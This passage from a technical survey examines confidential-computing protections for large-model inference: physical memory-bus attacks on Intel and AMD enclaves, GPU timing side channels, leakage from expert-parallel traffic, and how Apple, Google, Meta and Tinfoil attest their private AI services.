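Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix attacks that physically intercept memory traffic. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that it had documented the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It does not plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities, and TEE.fail did not change its position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how existing CPUs encrypt memory. Intel recommends an integrity mode on newer processors, which gives more protection against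 Battering RAM. But that mode is aimed at attackers who redirect memory, so it should not be expected to stop TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic. AMD announced its decision in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

The companies have a reasonable case, because large data centres have guards, cameras and strict access rules, and somebody would have to fit a probe to a running server without a colleague noticing. The Ritual post concedes this but argues that a secret legal order is a more realistic threat to a cloud customer than a technician with a probe. It quotes Dionna Glaze, who used to work on this technology at Google, as saying that the technology's purpose is to make "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

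Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers use TEEs so that they do not have to trust the operator, while the hardware's designers assume that the operator keeps the building secure. A hospital that rents from a large cloud provider still gains protection from remote administrators and other customers. It gains much less if it rents from an unknown company with a few servers, because that company could take its time attacking its own hardware.

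Intel has also published a way for an operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular CPU. The Ritual post calls this the most important near-term development, though the tools for it had not been released when the post was published. The signed statement would help expose a report forged on a CPU outside the operator's control, but it would not help a hospital whose operator is the attacker, since the operator signs the statement.

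### A neighbour on another GPU

Customers with separate GPUs may still share the server's CPU memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this shared memory to spy on a language model running on another GPU. The attacker repeatedly times reads of its own buffer in CPU memory, which slow down when the victim's GPU moves data through the same memory controller.

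The delay depends heavily on how many pages of memory the victim touches. At a steady 4 GB/s, a victim that spread its traffic over a large area slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while one that reused a small area barely affected them. Song and colleagues attribute this to the hardware that translates memory addresses for devices. This hardware caches recent translations, and when a transfer covers too many pages, it has to fetch more translations from the shared memory. Turning the translation off removed the signal, which supports this explanation.

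The attacker could estimate the length of each answer with a rank correlation of 0.99. It could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy, because refusals tended to be shorter. A hospital might be more concerned about a neighbour detecting a refusal than learning the length of a summary, because a refusal suggests that somebody made a request the model treated as harmful.

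The attack worked on models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that constantly moved data to CPU memory, but the whole process failed for about a third of newly started victims. It found no usable signal in a production setup based on vLLM, whose transfers came in bursts.

Song and colleagues separated customers by process, container or user account, not by confidential VM, so their results do not show that confidential mode is vulnerable. The attack would probably need changes to work there, because an attacker whose own GPU is in confidential mode could not use its computing cores to read ordinary CPU memory. The victim's transfers would also go through bounce buffers, which would give a weak signal if the buffers reused a small area of memory. Giving customers separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the signal, and this defence should work with or without confidential mode.

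*PAGE404* (2026) reports a similar leak between customers who share one GPU. On NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with a Grace CPU, an attacker in one partition of the GPU estimated how many tokens a model in another partition had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The leak comes from delays when the hardware moves memory pages between the CPU and GPU. NVIDIA lists Grace as not supporting confidential computing, so the test did not involve a GPU attached to a confidential VM.

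Customers' traffic can also contend for the links between GPUs. *CloakLM* cites NVBleed, a study of covert and side channels on NVIDIA's multi-GPU interconnect. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode avoids the problem by giving one customer the whole fabric. Encryption would not prevent it on a shared B300 server, because two customers' messages can delay each other even when encrypted. Yin and Wang did not run all-reduces for two customers at once, so their partition tests do not show whether such delays occur. An operator could measure any delays by timing one customer's all-reduces while another starts and stops a large job.

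### What encrypted messages reveal about experts

Encryption hides a message's contents, but not its length, destination or timing. To hide the length and timing, the sender would have to pad every message to the same size and send at a constant rate, even when it has no data to send.

This leak is small for tensor and pipeline parallelism because the size of each exchange depends on how many tokens the GPUs are processing, not on which tokens they are. Expert parallelism reveals more because where each token is sent depends on the text.

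Suppose an operator spreads Kimi K3's 896 experts evenly over eight GPUs, and the router is equally likely to pick any of them as one of a token's 16. A given GPU then receives a particular token with probability:

1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 88%

The other 12% of the time, the GPU receives nothing. An observer who saw which of the eight GPUs received one user's token would gain about 4 bits of information per layer, or nearly 400 bits over 92 layers. The true total is lower because choices in different layers are related, but identifying one token in a vocabulary of 200,000 takes fewer than 18 bits, so the pattern could still easily be recognisable. Since Kimi K3's weights are public, an attacker could run a copy to learn which patterns go with which text.

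This calculation shows how much information the traffic could carry, but it doesn't demonstrate a working attack on a confidential server. Batching would make an attack harder, because each message would combine tokens from many users. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, says researchers have not systematically studied how attention, KV cache access or speculative decoding leak information inside TEEs. Speculative decoding is a plausible source of leaks, because the main model accepts more guesses when the text is predictable, and the number accepted affects the timing.

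Messages are also easier to observe between servers than inside one. Inside a server, they travel over NVLink, so an attacker would have to tap the link or control a switch. Between two servers in confidential mode, they pass through bounce buffers and the operator's network, where the host can easily record their sizes. Umans' arrangement, which spreads Kimi K3's experts over two servers, would therefore reveal more to the host than Lambda's pipeline.

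An engine could hide the destinations by sending every token to every GPU and discarding most of the padding on arrival. If the engine normally sends one copy of a token to each GPU that needs it, this would add only about 13% to the traffic on eight GPUs. On 32 GPUs, each would normally receive about 40% of the tokens, so the traffic would rise to two and a half times its normal level. Some GPUs would still do more work than others, and their timing or power use might reveal this.

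### What one compromised GPU can see and change

If an attacker takes over one of eight GPUs, perhaps through a firmware flaw, NVLink encryption doesn't help, because that GPU is a legitimate member of the group and has the keys. The damage depends on how the operator split the model.

| Split across eight GPUs | Weights on the compromised GPU | User data it can see | Answers it can corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
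| Tensor parallelism | About an eighth of every layer | The complete vector for every token after each all-reduce, and part or all of the KV cache | All |
| Pipeline parallelism | All of an eighth of the layers | Every token's vector at those layers, and their KV cache | All |
| Expert parallelism | About an eighth of the experts, plus its share of attention | The vectors sent to its experts, and the cache for any attention it handles | Nearly all |
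| Data parallelism | The whole model | Everything from its own users and nothing from the others | Only those of its own users |

Splitting a model protects the weights much better than the prompts. Under tensor parallelism, the attacker gets only an eighth of the weights but sees all of the hospital's record as it passes through the model. With a model such as Kimi K2.6, the GPU may also hold the entire KV cache. The *SpliTEE* tests showed that intermediate values can be enough to reconstruct most of a prompt.

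A pipeline offers little more privacy. The GPU with the first layers works on data very close to the original text, and the one with the last layers helps produce the answer. The data on the middle GPUs reveals the text less directly, but they still process every token.

Expert parallelism does little to keep tokens from individual GPUs, even though each expert processes only some of them. A GPU with an eighth of Kimi K3's experts would receive about 88% of tokens in any one layer, and practically every token would reach it in at least one of the 92 layers. Even with 32 GPUs, each would almost certainly receive every token at some point.

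The weights that the compromised GPU doesn't hold are not completely safe either. Under tensor parallelism, an attacker who controls that GPU can read the inputs and outputs of most parts of the model. The attacker could collect many of these input-output pairs and train a replacement for each part separately. The pairs reveal much more detail than the model's final answers alone, but copying a frontier model this way would still take a great deal of data and computing power.

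Data parallelism is the worst case for the model owner, because one compromised GPU exposes the whole model, but the best for the hospital, because seven of the eight GPUs never process its record. This is another reason the two parties may disagree about the safest design.

A compromised GPU can also change the answer without breaking any encryption. It could add a false value to an all-reduce, and the other GPUs would accept it because it would carry a valid authentication tag. An attacker would need skill to make the model state a particular wrong dose, but could easily make its summary unreliable. Freivalds' test, which Slalom uses to check untrusted GPUs, could in principle catch incorrect matrix products. However, the engine would need precomputed checks for each GPU's weights and would have to allow for normal rounding differences.

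The hospital could instead process the same record on two independent servers and compare the summaries. The Ritual post argues that extra operators improve integrity, because one honest operator can expose a wrong result, but weaken confidentiality, because the secret could leak from any of them. For a patient's record, the added risk of a leak might outweigh the benefit of catching a wrong summary.

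### Does every extra GPU add risk?

If each device has the same chance *p* of being compromised during a year, and the devices fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* devices fails is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses a value of 0.1% for *p*, chosen only for illustration.

| Devices | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|
| One GPU | 0.1% |
| Eight GPUs | 0.8% |
| Eight GPUs and four switches, as on Hopper | 1.2% |
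| 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as in a Vera Rubin rack | 10.2% |

For small numbers, the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of devices. This matters for the hospital because, under most splits, one bad GPU is enough to expose its record.

By the same reasoning, the weights of a model split by tensor parallelism would be extremely safe. An attacker would have to compromise all eight GPUs to copy all the weights directly, and the chance of eight independent failures is 0.001⁸, or one in a trillion trillion.

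That figure is meaningless in practice because the GPUs are not independent. All eight run the same firmware, signed by the same company, and they share a driver and a building. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a usable hole in the firmware, the chance of losing all the weights is also about 1%, however many pieces the operator splits them into, because the same hole would probably work on every GPU in the server.

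Shen and Qin's attack on EPYC Milan starts from a flaw that these processors share, a mistake in code that AMD builds into the chip and cannot change after manufacture. Compromising 36 of them would therefore not have been 36 times harder than compromising one.

A shared flaw also weakens the argument for smaller groups of GPUs. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halves the risk from separate faults, such as a single tampered card, but not the risk from a flaw they all share. To guard against a shared flaw, a key service has to rely on the firmware checks described earlier, which fail if the attacker can forge the firmware version, as on Milan.

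## Who runs large models this way, and on what hardware?

Apple, Google and Meta each run a confidential AI service for consumers, and smaller companies sell confidential inference to businesses. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody but the user see the data, "not even Apple staff". The service ran only on Apple chips until June 2026, when Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres.

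Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. It powers Pixel phone features such as summaries of recordings, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests wording. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), a security paper from Meta, describes its design. The table also includes Tinfoil, which sells access to open models.

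| System | Model | Chips for one copy of the model | What joins the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute in Apple's data centres | Apple's own, size not given | Apple chips, number not given | The 2026 announcement does not say |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Apple's own, built with Gemini technology, size not given | NVIDIA GPUs, number not given | The 2026 announcement does not say |
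| Private AI Compute | Gemini, size not given | TPUs, number not given | Encrypted channels between servers; the 2025 brief does not cover links between TPUs |
| Private Processing | Size not given | H100s, several for some uses | Unencrypted NVLink |
| Tinfoil | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion parameters | Eight B300s in its published tests | Encrypted NVLink |

### Links between the chips

Apple did not name the generation of NVIDIA GPU in its announcement. Saleem (2026), in *Apple Quietly Surrenders To A Compromise On The New Siri*, reported that it was the B200. If so, the hardware can encrypt NVLink traffic. But Apple does not say whether its models need more than one GPU, so outsiders cannot tell whether any user data crosses NVLink.

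In Google's Private AI Compute service, servers attest one another and encrypt the traffic between them, according to the technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). This protects a request on its way to the server that runs the model. A large model would also send activations between TPUs. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, a pod can connect thousands of TPUs over a dedicated network, and a group of them can work as a single machine. Neither document says whether that network encrypts its traffic.

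Meta is more open about this weakness. It warns in its paper that when a model needs several H100s, the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted, and someone might intercept "user data or its derivatives". The confidential VM also accepts only the NVSwitch versions that Meta has approved, which suggests that Meta uses Hopper's Protected PCIe mode. Meta defends the design by saying that NVLink is very fast and that nobody sells equipment to tap it. This argument has the same flaw as NVIDIA's similar one, because Meta owns the servers. Meta says it is still evaluating hardware with NVLink encryption, such as Blackwell.

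Only Tinfoil's row in the table is complete, but it describes Verma and Drean's benchmarks, and Tinfoil may arrange its live service differently. The company does say it runs every model in an enclave.

### What can an outsider check?

Apple promises to publish all the software that runs on Private Cloud Compute, and to give researchers access to live machines in a special research mode. An Apple device sends data only to software that Apple has approved. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that the published programs are compiled, lack the labels that would make them easier to read, and do not come from reproducible builds. Researchers can therefore study the programs, but cannot rebuild them to confirm that they match their source code. Apple also offers no interface for other companies' software, so outsiders cannot independently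 test the model's accuracy or bias, and a hospital, for example, could not build its own record summariser on the service.

On Google Cloud, Apple has added two protections against stolen-key attacks. It keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of every machine in the fleet, and it requires components that could leak user data to have attestation from at least two independent vendors' roots of trust. If an attacker buys an Intel CPU and extracts its signing key, as TEE.fail did, a report forged with that key should fail because the CPU is not in the ledger and a second vendor's hardware would not attest to the software. Google itself would be harder to defend against, since it runs the data centers and makes Titan, one of the security chips involved.

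Apple also includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base, whereas most designs try to exclude them. This means more components must be trusted, but Apple says it will open the host software to the same inspection and bar privileged access to it. That seems sensible, because a hostile host can mount side-channel attacks that a confidential VM does not stop. Apple said in June that it would phase in these protections during a summer preview and publish an updated security guide later in the year.

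Outsiders could check less of Google's 2025 design. Google published hashes of its server programs, but outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence. Google commissioned a review from the security company NCC Group, which spent 100 person-days on the project. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found, among other things, that timing differences in the relay that hides users' internet addresses might reveal who sent a request, though they rated this as hard to exploit. The review covered the TPU platform's architecture but excluded the AMD confidential-computing platform that the other servers use.

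In September 2026, Google released an updated brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software, and the results of another audit. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that devices will be able to check the software before sending personal data. This check addresses the main gap in the 2025 version.

The same announcement, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), introduced a plan to store users' context between sessions. Until then, the service erased everything when a task ended. The stored data will be encrypted with keys that exist only on the user's devices, and an enclave will decrypt it briefly for each request. A compromised enclave could then expose a user's history as well as the current request, which makes every other protection more important.

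WhatsApp does more of the checking on the user's phone. Before it sends a message to Private Processing, the app:

1. checks that AMD's keys signed the attestation report
2. confirms that the report contains the random number the phone has just sent
3. checks for a signature from the internet company Cloudflare, which shows that Meta recorded the software in Cloudflare's log

Approved researchers can inspect the logged programs, but not the model weights or system prompts. Meta keeps those private and logs only their hashes. The log does not use a Merkle tree, a data structure that would make later changes detectable, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to alter it. Meta mentions this limitation only in a footnote.

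Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week audit, eight of them of high severity. One issue, which corresponds to step 2, was that attestation did not guarantee freshness, which could have let an attacker present old evidence. Some of the serious flaws could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees altogether, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The repairs did not change AMD's or NVIDIA's hardware, so genuine chips and valid signatures were not enough to guarantee privacy.

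Meta's paper also describes defences against two of the attacks in the previous section. The VM's boot software checks for corrupted hardware tables, which BadAML exploits, and Meta logs the identities of its authorised servers, including certificates for individual AMD chips. But the paper doesn't name the generation of AMD processor, which matters because the phone requires a minimum firmware version, and an attacker can forge that version on EPYC Milan chips.

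Some data leaves Private Processing by design. If a question needs current information, the model can write up to five web searches, each at most 100 characters long, and send them unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers. Users can see these searches afterwards and can turn the feature off.

The hospital would need a commercial service. With an open model such as Kimi K2.6, it could in principle use a hash to check that the weights on the server match the files Moonshot published. It could also run the attestation checks described earlier, which would leave the same gap around the NVLink switches. With Cohere's Model Vault, the weights are proprietary and the serving software is not yet public. Cohere plans to release the software so auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data, according to Kerner (2026), *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*. Until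 then, customers can verify which program is running but have to rely on Cohere's account of what that program does.

### When one company makes the chip, runs the service and owns the model

Attestation lets the user rely on a chip maker instead of the operator, so it is less useful when one company is both.

| System | Makes the main chips | Runs the servers | Owns the model |
|---|---|---|---|
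| Private Cloud Compute in Apple's data centres | Apple | Apple | Apple |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | NVIDIA, Intel and Google | Google | Apple |
| Private AI Compute | Google and AMD | Google | Google |
| Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA | Meta | Meta |
| Tinfoil with Kimi K2.6 | Intel and NVIDIA | Tinfoil | Moonshot, which publishes the weights |

Private AI Compute shows the difficulty most clearly. In the version that NCC Group reviewed, a central Google system called Borg Prime decided which servers were genuine:

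1. A server sends its attestation report to Borg Prime.
2. Borg Prime checks the report and gives the server a signed token that soon expires.
3. The server shows the token to Google's key store, which holds the private key for the service.
4. The key store uses that key to open the connection from the user's phone.

The phone held only the matching public key. If Google had configured Borg Prime to approve a modified server that copied users' data, the phone would not have detected it. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against Google as an organisation. They consider this unavoidable, because Google designs the TPUs and could always build a hidden channel into them.

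NCC Group's argument is right about the chips but understates the risk in the rest of the design. A hidden channel in the silicon would take years to plan and would leave physical evidence in every chip, whereas Google could issue a false token in moments, perhaps without leaving any evidence outside the company. A public software log that phones check themselves would make issuing false tokens much riskier, even though Google still makes the chip. The September 2026 changes are therefore worth more than NCC Group's argument suggests.

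Meta buys its chips from other companies, so it could not simply instruct its own staff to produce a false attestation report. Its threat model excludes collusion with those vendors. But the physical attacks on AMD and Intel processors show that an operator may be able to extract secrets without the vendor's help. Meta also writes the WhatsApp app, which performs all the checks, so a dishonest update could skip them. Users can export a report of the attestation evidence for each request, which gives researchers some chance of catching such an update.

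Who owns the servers also affects how much the weights need protecting. Google and Meta run their models on their own servers, so they mainly have to guard the weights against intruders and their own staff. Apple's models on Google Cloud sit in another company's buildings, as do the models of a developer that rents most of its computing power.

### Do frontier developers protect their own largest models this way?

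Google runs large models this way for part of its traffic. Its brief says that Private AI Compute serves the latest Gemini models, but the service covers particular features, not every Gemini request. NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' own premises. NVIDIA does not name the model or say how many GPUs it runs on.

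The public evidence for Anthropic is only a design, in a guide it wrote with Pattern Labs that does not claim Claude runs this way. AWS can read the prompts that Bedrock customers send to Claude. Anthropic also relies heavily on TPUs. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts its commitment at over a million, mostly for training but also for inference, with about 600,000 rented through Google Cloud. As of November 2026, Google's documentation stated that customers could not attach TPUs to its confidential VMs, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Anthropic may have a private arrangement, but Google's standard product would not have protected the rented TPUs.

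The evidence for OpenAI and Microsoft is more indirect. OpenAI uses 72-GPU racks at Google Cloud, but that does not show that anyone has turned on confidential mode. Microsoft rents confidential VMs with GPUs to customers, and its engineers help write attestation standards, but neither fact establishes that Microsoft or OpenAI serves its own largest models in such VMs.

Developers hesitate partly because they want to look for misuse, and their staff can't review prompts they can't read. Automated checks are easier to combine with confidentiality. Google runs its safety filters in enclaves, and Meta hides even the size of the traffic to its classifiers, because the size could reveal the classifiers' verdicts. A developer that needs human investigators would have to let flagged conversations out of the protected area and tell users when it does.

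### Accelerators from other companies

On November 9, 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a system for confidential inference (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Google Cloud's product page listed it as "coming soon". The system pairs TPUs with AMD processors, which check each TPU's identity and settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. This resembles TDISP and could avoid the bounce buffers that slow NVIDIA's systems. Google says the performance penalty is close to zero but has published no measurements to support this.

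Google and AMD call the 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. Yet Google had earlier described the TPU platform behind Private AI Compute as "comparable to a typical TEE". Perhaps the newer claim covers only systems that customers can rent. Otherwise, the older platform must depend more on Google's software and procedures than that description suggests.

Each TPU in the 8tx has 216 GB of memory, so Kimi K3's files would need at least eight of them. The links between TPUs therefore matter as much as NVLink does for NVIDIA. AMD says prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted "in transit", but this could refer only to the connection between the AMD processor and the TPU. TechRadar notes that key security details are still unpublished. Select customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres. The model owner would then have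 to trust hardware in somebody else's building, so these customers should ask about the links between TPUs first.

AMD's part in the 8tx is to protect the host, so the 8tx is no evidence of protection for AMD's Instinct GPUs. A buyer would have to confirm that a particular Instinct system implements UALink's encryption and can prove that the encryption is on. AWS's medical demonstration kept the whole model on a CPU, so it is also no evidence of protection for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, or for the links between Trainium chips.
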